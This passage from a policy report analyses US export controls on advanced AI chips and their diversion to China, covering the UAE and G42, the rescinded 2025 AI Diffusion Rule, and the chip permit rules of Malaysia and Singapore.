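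If the rule diverted smugglers to other countries, exports of advanced chips to the newly covered countries should have grown more slowly after November 2023, and exports to their uncovered neighbours should have grown faster. Public trade statistics are a poor way to check this, because customs codes do not separate chips above BIS's thresholds from those below, and demand for AI chips was rising quickly almost everywhere. No published figures appear to overcome these problems.

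The court cases and investigations are consistent with such displacement of diverted trade to countries without controls. The buyers in the Super Micro, Megaspeed and Singapore fraud cases operated in Thailand, Singapore or Malaysia, all outside the 2023 rule. But smugglers might have preferred Southeast Asia anyway, because it is close to China and has many data centres. Estimating how much trade the rule moved would require knowing how many chips smugglers were taking through the newly covered countries before the rule took effect.

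These cases make up most of the known allegations, so there is little public evidence that smugglers used the Emirates. Licensing may have deterred them. American officials also took a long time to approve the sales, so too few chips may have gone there for anyone to steal many.

### G42 and its Chinese connections

The officials' main concern in the Emirates was G42, an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother.

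In 2022 American intelligence agencies learned that G42 had supplied technology that ended up with Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company under American sanctions, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Middle East Eye. China reportedly used the technology to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. It included software for optimising a missile's flight, so a licence requirement for chips would not have stopped the transfer. But the transfer gave officials reason to worry about what G42 would do with better computers.

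The next year the CIA sent an officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to find out whether the United States could trust Tahnoon. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Cold War*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, his mission turned into a back channel between the two governments. The Americans were also uneasy about G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, because of his past association with DarkMatter, a company that American investigators had linked to surveillance. After the Americans raised their concerns, G42 removed Huawei equipment, strengthened its compliance and reduced its reliance on Chinese technology.

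G42 made these changes while it was trying to get American chips, so the licence requirement probably helped, because it gave the United States something to withhold. Without the requirement, officials would have had to put G42 on a blacklist or persuade American suppliers not to sell.

The Biden administration approved chip exports to a Microsoft facility in the Emirates. It planned to bar China, Chinese officials and anyone under sanctions from using the facility, according to GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE*. These conditions dealt with remote access, the use of chips over a network by someone who does not possess them. An inspector could have confirmed that all the chips were in place without learning who was using them.

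### The agreement of May 2025 and the wait for chips

In April 2025, *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson, 2025) advised the new Trump administration to be wary as the Emirates courted it for more chips. A month later President Trump visited the Gulf and announced an agreement to give the Emirates more access to advanced chips and to build the largest AI campus outside the United States there. According to The Cipher Brief, the White House said that the Emirates had committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion". The Emirates also promised to match their investment at home with investment in American AI data centres.

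The campus was to have a capacity of 5 gigawatts. By the earlier figures for server power, that could run up to 4 million chips, not counting the power needed for cooling. G42 had asked for 100,000 chips a year in previous talks, and one year's chips would use about a fortieth of that capacity.

Officials held up even those sales because they feared that China would gain access to the chips, and they could not agree on whether to sell directly to Tahnoon's company, according to another Wall Street Journal report relayed by Middle East Eye. The administration approved some sales late in 2025, but for far fewer than 100,000 chips a year. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* reports that the Commerce Department first pressed the Emirates to fulfil their investment pledges, and that it attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the sales.

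In 2023 BIS promised to presume approval for exports to countries like the Emirates. That limited officials' reasons for refusing a licence but did little to stop them from delaying a decision. Delay does the government little harm, whereas a company with a half-built data centre loses money every month. Officials could therefore ask for things unrelated to where the chips would end up, such as an investment pledge, which may have been good for the American economy but gave no assurance about who would use the chips in Abu Dhabi.

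In February 2026, G42 announced that it would track its chips cryptographically and verify who was using them. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, told a congressional committee that this could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to G42's clusters and might become a model for other large companies. At that stage, the plan was voluntary, and G42 had announced only "its intent to develop and implement" it (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*).

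### The rule of July 2026

The Emirates made much faster progress after they joined the United States in its war against Iran in 2026. They carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Emirati officials then lobbied the White House directly for more favourable treatment under the EAR. They pointed out that India's trade benefits had improved after it became a Major Defense Partner of the United States, a title the Emirates had held since 2024.

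On 10 July BIS took the Emirates out of D:4 and D:3, the latter of which covers chemical and biological concerns, and put them in A:5. No other Middle Eastern state has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. The Emirati government and approved companies can now get many military goods, satellites and other sensitive items under a licence exception.

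Under the logic of the 2023 rule, this move would have ended the chip licence requirement altogether, because countries in A:5 are exempt. BIS kept the requirement by naming the Emirates separately, and then exempted particular recipients. They are listed in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors;
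- G42 and a related company, Core42, until 6 April 2027;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Everyone else in the Emirates still needs a licence for advanced chips. BIS intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company. Other companies can ask to join the exempt list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The rule gives the Defense Department no formal role in that decision.

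G42 and Core42 have 270 days to become American companies or apply to stay on the list, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly owned by American investors. That would give American authorities more power over its owners and managers, but the data centres would still be in Abu Dhabi.

BIS expects the whole rule to save only about 50 licence applications a year, across all kinds of goods, but one application can cover thousands of chips. The exemption also means that officials can no longer attach conditions to each licence or stop supply by refusing the next application. The July rule contains no reporting conditions for G42's future chip purchases. G42 must still obey the EAR's restrictions on users and uses, and the conditions in its earlier licences presumably continue to apply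 to the chips it bought under them.

An approved list can make licensing more accurate. In the earlier screening example, officials stopped 12 of 20 diversions and blocked 49 honest sales. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 shipments go to companies that never divert, and officials exempt those companies. All 20 diversions are then among the remaining 200 shipments. At the same error rates, officials still stop 12 diversions but block only 9 honest sales.

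If the exempt companies are responsible for 10 of the diversions, however, officials stop only 6 and never review those 10. An approved list for the Emirates is useful only if the companies on it can be trusted. Few people worry that Microsoft will smuggle chips to China, and the argument is mostly about G42.

### The dispute over G42's exemption

Commerce Department staff had advised against relaxing the controls in 2025, according to a Politico investigation summarised in Russian in Mail.ru's *Politico*. They warned that G42 relied on systems that outsiders could enter, and that it used Huawei equipment and services. Some of its Emirati partners also employed executives who had worked for Chinese technology companies or invested in them. The staff's superiors, including Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, reportedly disregarded the warnings.

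The warning about Huawei seems to conflict with the report that G42 had removed Huawei equipment. G42 may have removed it from only some sites, or the staff may have relied on older information. An independent inspection could settle the matter, but the government has not published one.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, raised a different objection in an August letter to the Commerce Secretary (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She wrote that every other country in A:5 belongs to at least one of the international groups that coordinate export controls. The Emirates belong to none and have not tried to join. Membership would commit them to common control lists and make it easier for other governments to question their decisions, though it would not prove that they enforce their controls. Warren also asked how BIS would detect diversion once exporters no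 longer had to file licence applications and end-use documents for many goods.

Two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, asked what the Emirates had changed to justify the upgrade. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026), overstates how badly the Emirates had ranked before, since it links D:3 and D:4 to arms embargoes, which are the subject of D:5. But their question is fair, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cites the Emirates' "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of sensitive U.S. technology" without giving inspection results or other evidence of how well they were keeping it.

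Critics also suspect a corrupt motive. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently helped to start. Democrats in Congress call this a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. The timing does not show that the investment influenced the rule, and the war is another possible explanation. But the timing makes the lack of a published security assessment harder to defend.

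The government bases its case on the Emirates' conduct as a partner. In the Federal Register, BIS describes them as a regional leader in controlling strategic trade, and says it keeps an export control officer in the country and works closely with the authorities there to monitor shipments. Helberg told Congress that the Emirates had worked to address American concerns about particular transactions with China, and that the United States had similar worries about most of its partners, including Canada. An American official told the Wall Street Journal that the decision to fight Iran had shown the Emirates to be a reliable ally.

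The war is good evidence that the Emirati government will not help Iran, which was the main fear in 2007, but it is much weaker evidence about China. The Emirates can oppose Iran and still do business with Chinese technology companies, and Emirati traders can divert goods to either country without their government's approval.

Another point in the government's favour is that G42 is easier to watch than the small traders whom American inspectors visited in Dubai. It runs large data centres at known addresses and would lose a great deal if Washington cut off its supply, so it is unlikely to ship chips to China. Remote use is a more plausible risk, and G42's promised tracking system could help with that if American officials can check the user records themselves.

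In 2007 the Commerce Department gave up its threat while the Emirati export control law was still a draft. This time it has already granted the favoured status, but the United States still has some leverage. The chip exemption for G42, the most controversial beneficiary of that status, expires in April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Before extending it, officials could ask for a count of the company's chips and a record of who has used them.

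## The worldwide chip licence rule of 2025

Under the licence requirement of 2023, a smuggler could avoid American licensing officials by buying chips in a country that was not on BIS's lists. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have removed that option by requiring a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, but BIS abandoned the rule two days earlier, so nobody has observed its effect on diversion.

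The rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to every foreign destination, which is as far as destination-wide licensing can go. Much of its text consists of exceptions and limits, without which BIS would have had to review every foreign sale of these chips.

### Three groups of countries

BIS put 18 close partners in the most favoured group. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an online copy of the rule's text, lists them as Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A licence exception let companies in these places buy chips without individual licences, provided their ultimate parents were also headquartered in the group or in the United States. For example, a Singaporean company's German subsidiary needed a licence.

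Sales to the 18 partners came with some conditions, although the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that "no restrictions" applied to them. Each buyer had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to a company from outside the group without BIS's permission. It also had to promise not to rent them to such a company for training the most advanced AI models. Exporters had to send BIS the certificate only if the customer was receiving 253 million TPP of chips, which is about 16,000 Nvidia H100s.

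At the other extreme, BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and for companies headquartered in any of these places.

All other countries fell into a middle group, which included Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and the Emirates, but also India, Switzerland, Poland and Israel. BIS presumed approval for sales to each of these countries until that country reached a quantity limit.

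### The national limits

Each country in the middle group could receive 790 million TPP of licensed chips between 2025 and 2027. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, so the limit equalled about 50,000 H100s. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count towards the limit. BIS could double it for a country whose government gave the United States assurances. The White House wanted these agreements to cover export controls, technology security and clean energy, although clean energy has little to do with diversion.

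Once a country had reached its limit, BIS would apply a policy of denial. Unlike ordinary licence review, this capped the loss even if buyers deceived officials. The roughly 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case would have exceeded Thailand's basic limit for all three years combined if they were at least as powerful as H100s.

A limit on quantity applies equally to honest and dishonest buyers. A smuggler who applied early could have used up a country's allowance and left a hospital there with nothing. Smugglers could also have spread their orders across countries. Ten countries at the basic limit could together have received about 500,000 H100s, not far below Epoch AI's central estimate for all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The limit was also the same for every country, so India could buy no more than Luxembourg.

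### Approved data-centre operators

Companies that wanted more chips could apply for approval as data-centre operators. BIS would examine each company once, and those it approved could then import chips without a licence for each shipment. Those imports did not count against the host country's limit.

Operators from the United States and the 18 partners could apply for universal status, which let them build in any country outside the embargoed group. They could place no more than 7% of their total AI computing power in any one middle-group country, so a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put the equivalent of up to 70,000 in Malaysia. They could place no more than 25% in all middle-group countries together, and American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

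National status covered a single country and was open to companies from the middle group. The limit for each company rose every quarter, from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. G42, which had asked for 100,000 chips a year, might have got most of them this way. It would first have had to show that it no longer relied on equipment from Huawei, since BIS required approved operators to remove certain Chinese chips and network equipment from their supply chains.

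These operators would have faced much closer supervision than ordinary licence holders. The rule required them to report their chip inventory twice a year, keep records for BIS to inspect, and either post guards around the clock or install an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Applicants for national status also had to supply a list of customers and explain how they would verify that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the chips and a nearby secure server, because the signal would take too long if someone had moved the chips to another continent.

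Twice-yearly inventories could have helped settle whether any chips were missing at Megaspeed, but they depend on honest reporting unless an inspector also counts the chips.

### The exception for small orders

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not want to review every university's purchase, so it let any customer outside the embargoed group receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. That is about 1,700 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. At the earlier estimate of $31,000 a chip, they would cost about $53 million, which is a small order only by the standards of AI companies. When BIS announced the rule, it explained that these chips did not count against the national limit either.

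| Route | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per parent company | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| Licensed sales, per country | 790 million for 2025–27 | 50,000 |
| Licensed sales, with government assurances | up to 1.58 billion for 2025–27 | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, per company and country | 5.06 billion by 2027 | 320,000 |

A smuggler would have needed 59 separate buyers to equip a cluster of 100,000 H100s through this exception in one year. Because the limit applied to each calendar year, 30 buyers would have been enough if each ordered in December and again in January. A 10,000-chip cluster would have needed six buyers in one year, or three ordering in both December and January. The 1,776 chips in the Hao Global case would have slightly exceeded one buyer's annual allowance if they were all H100s.

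BIS anticipated some of this and counted each buyer's purchases under its ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. It also added together the chips that a customer bought from every seller, including any bought through intermediaries. The exception did not cover later transfers within the country, and companies with Chinese parents could not use it.

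The buyer had to certify that it was still within its limit, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certificate within 30 days of shipping. For a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, the exporter also had to notify BIS beforehand. A smuggler could have avoided the advance notice by splitting each allowance into nine shipments. BIS would then have learned of the sales only from the certificates, after the chips had left.

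The weak point was that one person could secretly control 59 companies through different nominal owners, and each company could sign a false certificate and pass as an unrelated customer. The certificates would have given investigators names and dates to compare, and dozens of new companies each ordering almost exactly 1,700 chips would have looked suspicious. But no single order required officials' approval, so they would have had to notice the pattern themselves.

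### The case for covering every country

A licence requirement that applies only to named hubs encourages smugglers to move to another hub. BIS then has to identify the new hub and write another rule, and the chips may be gone before it does. If every country is already covered, officials don't have to guess where the trade will shift. The rule would have covered Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand without anyone having to accuse their governments of tolerating diversion.

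Chips could still be diverted under the worldwide rule. A German company could buy them without an individual licence, and if it secretly resold them to China, American officials would again have had to prove what the exporter knew. A smuggler could also buy chips inside the United States, since a domestic sale needs no export licence. The White House said the partner countries had "robust technology protection regimes", which is a reason to expect less smuggling there, though a buyer's certificate was reliable only if the buyer was honest.

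Worldwide coverage also makes screening less efficient, because most countries are not hubs. Suppose smugglers divert 3% of the world's chips. At the error rates in the earlier example, officials who reviewed 1,000 shipments from around the world would stop 18 diversions and block about 49 honest sales. In hubs where one chip in five is diverted, they would stop three diversions for each honest sale they blocked. Exempting the partners and small orders would have brought BIS's results closer to those in hubs.

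BIS also wanted to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and partner countries. For the first time, it controlled the export of AI models themselves, requiring licences to send abroad the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the requirement applied at first to models whose training had taken at least 10^26 operations. The aim of controlling where models were trained also explains why BIS limited even American companies' data centres abroad. Few people suspected those companies of smuggling, so the limits are hard to justify as a measure against diversion.

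### Objections and replies

The rule offended some friendly governments. *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, by Cassidy Levy Kent, reports that when BIS dropped the rule, the bureau criticised it for relegating partners to "second-tier" status. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 partners, although goods normally move freely between all 27. A Dutch company could have bought chips for Rotterdam without a licence, but would have needed one, or approval as an operator, to move them to a customer in Warsaw. Israel lost the exemption BIS had given it in 2023.

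The White House replied that 50,000 chips was a generous allowance for foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses, and that countries could get a larger allowance by cooperating. It also called the treatment of small orders an improvement on the status quo. That was true for the Emirates and Kazakhstan, where companies already needed licences for the most powerful chips. But a university in Poland or Singapore had previously needed neither a licence nor a certificate, so the exception for small orders added paperwork.

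Critics also thought the rule would overload exporters and officials. BIS itself later called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", in a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. An exporter had to attach a purchase order to each licence application and calculate the total TPP. Officials had to keep a running total for every country, vet operators and read their reports.

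The White House expected that most customers would never have to apply because the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders would fall under the small-order exception, though it gave no figure. If 95 customers order 200 chips each and five order 20,000 each, officials who exempt small orders review 95% fewer customers but still cover 84% of the chips. Approving an operator once would also save work on later shipments. These savings are plausible, but BIS would have had to do much of the vetting at the start, and its promise to decide on complete applications for universal status within 30 days was never tested.

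Companies' main objection was that they would lose sales. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* reported that many in the American technology industry had warned that the rule would disrupt and harm US companies. A data-centre owner whose country had reached its limit might have bought Chinese chips instead. Buying American-designed chips made in Taiwan would not have avoided the limit, because BIS extended its jurisdiction to advanced chips made anywhere with certain American technology.

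In 2025 Chinese chips were still a weak alternative for training, and even developers in China rarely relied on them for notable models. This suggests that American companies would have lost fewer sales at first than they feared, and that some refused buyers would have waited or built less. A limit lasting until 2027 might still have helped Chinese chipmakers find customers abroad and improve their products. The White House expected the opposite in the long run, arguing that approving trusted operators in advance would help ensure that the world's AI "runs on American rails".

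After BIS announced the repeal, lawyers at Jenner & Block wrote that the policy concerns behind the rule still applied. Their view is a stronger argument for addressing the problem than for the quantity limits, because a future administration could share those concerns and still prefer to require licences for only a few hubs.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

BIS had delayed compliance so that companies could study and comment on the rule, according to FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a copy of the official notice. The Federal Register (2025) recorded 67 comments. The delay also gave buyers in countries such as Singapore four months to order without a licence.

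On 13 May 2025, with two days of the comment period left, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that BIS also objected to the burden on companies and the damage to diplomatic relations. The bureau promised a much simpler replacement but did not publish one for 18 months.

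During that time, exporters could keep sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil and many other countries without a licence, unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company or another export control applied. It was unclear whether Chinese-owned buyers were excluded until BIS issued guidance in May 2026. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reported that nobody knew how many chips had gone to these buyers in the meantime.

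BIS did not enforce worldwide licensing in 2025, so estimates of smuggling that year cannot show what it would have achieved. The rule may have had some effect in advance. Super Micro servers worth $510 million allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025, around the time exporters were due to comply. The people involved could have been hurrying to beat the deadline, but the orders had been growing anyway and the timing may be a coincidence.

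BIS stopped enforcing the rule without repealing it. At Senator Warren's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined BIS's announcement, which had been published in two versions. One "announced" the repeal, while the other "initiated" it. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued on 12 May, GAO concluded that the worldwide rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress.

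The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the worldwide rule, since the government generally has five years to bring a case. A company that relied on the announcement would have had a good argument in its defence, but a cautious one might still have given up the sale.

BIS finally repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, when it introduced narrower licence requirements for five countries and for remote access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed the controls on model weights and several licence exceptions, and restored the earlier requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It kept American jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad, whatever their destination. It also kept an exception for shipments to factories and warehouses that make or store chips for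 customers outside the embargoed countries. Under the 2025 text, companies using that exception had to count the chips entering and leaving each site and update their records at least every six months.

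## Malaysia's and Singapore's own controls on chip shipments

After BIS dropped the worldwide rule in May 2025, American law still forbade anyone to send advanced chips on from Malaysia or Singapore to China without a licence. But American officials had to rely on Malaysian officials to open crates at Kuala Lumpur airport, because they had no power to do so themselves.

In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for advanced chips that leave or cross its territory. Singapore introduced no such permit, but it investigates traders who may have broken its existing laws, for instance by lying about where goods are going.

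### Malaysia's directive of July 2025

Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced the permit on 14 July 2025, with immediate effect. The announcement followed news that the United States planned to block chip shipments through countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025). The prospect of an American control may therefore have led Malaysia to introduce its own, as seems to have happened in the Emirates in 2007.

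The ministry's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) is based on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all clause for goods not on Malaysia's list of strategic items. Chips on the list already need a permit, as Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* points out. The directive's main thresholds match the American ones of 2023, and it also covers some weaker data-centre chips and computers that contain any of these chips.

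The ministry's announcement referred to American-made chips, but the directive does not require that a chip be American-made. Taken literally, that condition would exclude most Nvidia chips, which are made in Taiwan. As written, the directive would also apply to a Chinese chip above the thresholds.

It covers exports, transshipment and transit, including through free zones. Unlike the British rules of 2010, it makes no exception for goods that are only transferred between aircraft on the way to another destination.

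The directive is less clear about who must act. Under its third paragraph, a trader must give 30 days' notice if he knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips are for a "restricted activity", which covers work on weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, and dealings with people who do such work. But the ministry's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* tells everyone whose product meets the thresholds, or who cannot tell whether it does, to submit an assessment form 30 days ahead. Officials then decide whether the shipment needs a permit.

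The difference could matter in court, where a trader who sent servers to a Chinese shopping website without filing the form could argue that he had no reason to suspect a link with weapons. But he would need evidence that he had checked for one. Lawyers quoted in W.Media's *Malaysia's chip restrictions still stay despite lifting of ban* warned that exporters cannot claim ignorance without checking the product, the user and the use.

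An applicant for a Malaysian permit must give the model and number of chips, the end user's name and address, the intended use, the route, the carrier and the final destination, and must include the re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's export classification. The licence requirement gives American law some force at the Malaysian border. An official can refuse the permit if there is no American licence, without having to work out what a buyer in Shenzhen will do with the chips.

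Individuals who knowingly break the rule face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both. The maximum fine for a company is RM20 million (roughly $5 million). That is the price of about 20 eight-chip servers, so the prison term is probably the stronger deterrent for anyone planning a large diversion. Those who break the rule without intent or knowledge face half of each maximum.

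In July 2026 Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization (WTO) of the measure. The WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) classes it as "non-automatic licensing", which means officials may refuse a permit. Neither the notification nor the guideline gives figures on permits or seizures, which would help to show how often officials refuse.

### Chips that arrive without a record

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." According to the newspaper's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, he had asked the United States for a list of the importers so that customs officers could check whether the equipment later left the country.

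Without a register of imports, an exit permit requirement is easy to evade. Suppose a data centre imports 1,000 servers, and someone there ships 300 of them to China labelled as machine parts, without applying for a permit. Customs officers have no record that would make them suspect the crates. With a register, an inspector who counted only 700 servers at the data centre could ask to see the permits for the other 300.

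The directive does not apply if the chips stay in Malaysia and a Chinese company uses them over a network. Malaysian data centres do not have to tell the government who their end users are. People in the industry estimated that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity served the Chinese market.

### Malaysia's measures against blacklisted companies

On 10 November 2026 Johari said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign authority had formally asked for an inquiry. Three days later his ministry said it was checking with customs whether any chips brought into Malaysia had left again and, if so, whether lawfully.

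The government went further after BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November. The ministry announced that Malaysia's investment agency would advise every data-centre operator in the country not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Johari then told the Cabinet that Malaysian companies were not to do business with them, *Malaysian Firms Told To Avoid US-Blacklisted Companies Over NVIDIA Chip Issue* reported.

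The American blacklist mainly stops new supplies, but these measures could also hurt the companies by cutting off power to servers already installed in a data centre that evicts them. The evicted companies would then have to move their servers, and customs officers would need to know where they were taken.

Ownership is also hard to establish. One of the seven, MSFusion, denies any equity relationship with Megaspeed, according to *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*. Megaspeed had named MSFusion as a wholly owned subsidiary in 2024, but by 2026 MSFusion's only shareholder was a company with "Cayman" in its name.

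Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said that the country had not approved the shipments in question (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). This is weak reassurance, because a smuggler would not have asked for approval and the directive did not exist when Megaspeed began importing chips in 2023.

### Why Singapore does not enforce American controls

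Singapore's main export control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, covers the export, transshipment, transit and brokering of goods on a list that follows four international regimes: the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods, the Australia Group on chemical and biological weapons, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In its *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025), the Ministry of Trade and Industry classed the American chip rules as unilateral controls, which Singapore is not legally obliged to enforce.

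The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, defended this policy in Parliament in February 2025. He argued that any of the world's 200 countries could issue its own export controls, and that a small state depends on rules that many countries have agreed on. He wanted to be able "to say the same thing in Beijing and Washington". His remarks are in the ministry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025).

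This explains why Singapore does not have to enforce American law, but it does not rule out Singapore adopting a similar control of its own. Malaysia did so by using American thresholds in a Malaysian directive. If Singapore did the same, it would find it harder to convince Beijing that it treats all its trading partners alike.

Some diversion is still illegal under Singaporean law. It bars traders from giving customs false documents or incorrect declarations, and prosecutors have brought fraud charges over false statements to server suppliers. A trader who promises that servers will stay in Singapore and then sends them to China may therefore have committed a crime in Singapore, while one who sends them openly, with accurate papers, may have broken only American law.

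On 4 April 2025 the ministry and Singapore Customs issued a joint advisory, *Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies* (2025). It told businesses to take account of other countries' export controls, and encouraged them to screen end users and watch for abnormal shipping routes. It also warned of action against anyone who uses "fraudulent or dishonest practices" to evade foreign controls that apply to them. The advisory did not create a permit. In a later circular, Singapore Customs (2025) asked traders to describe their goods more fully, so that officials could better see what was passing through Singapore.

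Singapore is more willing to help American officials carry out their own checks, as it did at Megaspeed in June 2025. In November 2026 the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help with further checks and said of the chips in Singapore's data centres, "We know exactly how they are deployed" (The Straits Times, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). His claim contrasts with Johari's admission two weeks later. A week after the offer, Wong said the two governments were working out "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (The Straits Times, *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

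### Where the chips billed to Singapore go

According to most accounts of Singapore's role, 22% of Nvidia's revenue comes from Singapore, but only 1% of the chips are used there. The first figure is correct for the quarter that ended on 27 October 2024. Nvidia's *Segment Information* for that quarter shows $7.7 billion of revenue from Singapore out of $35.1 billion, or 21.9%. Nvidia assigned revenue to countries by the customer's billing address, and noted that most of the shipments billed to Singapore went elsewhere and that those to Singapore were "insignificant".

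The second figure comes from the trade ministry, which said that physical deliveries to Singapore came to less than 1% of Nvidia's overall revenue in the same quarter of 2024. The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments* reported this correctly, but The Straits Times called the figure a share of chips and dated it to 2025. The deliveries were therefore worth less than $351 million, which would buy about 11,000 chips at the earlier estimate of $31,000 each. If they were all billed in Singapore, they made up less than 5% of the revenue booked there.

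The ministry's figure may omit some chips that reached Singapore, because a server that another company built and sent there may not have counted as an Nvidia delivery.

Ordinary business practice explains most of the gap. Multinational companies often have a regional office handle the bills while suppliers deliver to data centres elsewhere. Nvidia's later accounts support this. *Segment Information* for the year to January 2026 sorts revenue by the location of customers' headquarters instead, and restates earlier years on the same basis. Customers based outside the United States, Taiwan and China brought in $4.4 billion in the year to January 2025. Nvidia had booked $17.4 billion to Singapore in the first nine months of that year, so at least $13 billion of that must have come from companies based in the United States, Taiwan or China.

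Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia booked $10.1 billion in revenue to Singapore in the quarter to July 2025, and that Nvidia said 99% of its revenue there from controlled data-centre chips came from customers based in the United States. This makes it unlikely that unknown Singaporean companies were buying chips directly from Nvidia on a large scale. It is weaker evidence against resale, since an American server maker may count as an American customer regardless of who buys its servers. The alleged diversion in the Super Micro case began with such a sale.

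### What a customs officer in Singapore can see

Suppose a Singaporean company orders servers from a maker in Taiwan for delivery to Johor, in Malaysia. The maker sends the invoice to Singapore but ships the servers directly to Johor, so Singapore's customs officers have no declaration or cargo to inspect. Singapore's police can obtain the company's contracts and bank records, but those show only where the company said the servers were going. To find out whether the servers then went to China, the police need Malaysia's shipping records or an inspection in Johor.

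Singapore could regulate some sales of this kind because its law on strategic goods also covers brokering. If Singapore added advanced chips to its list, a company could need a permit to arrange a sale between two foreign countries. Officials could then punish a broker who had no permit, though they still could not stop the shipment.

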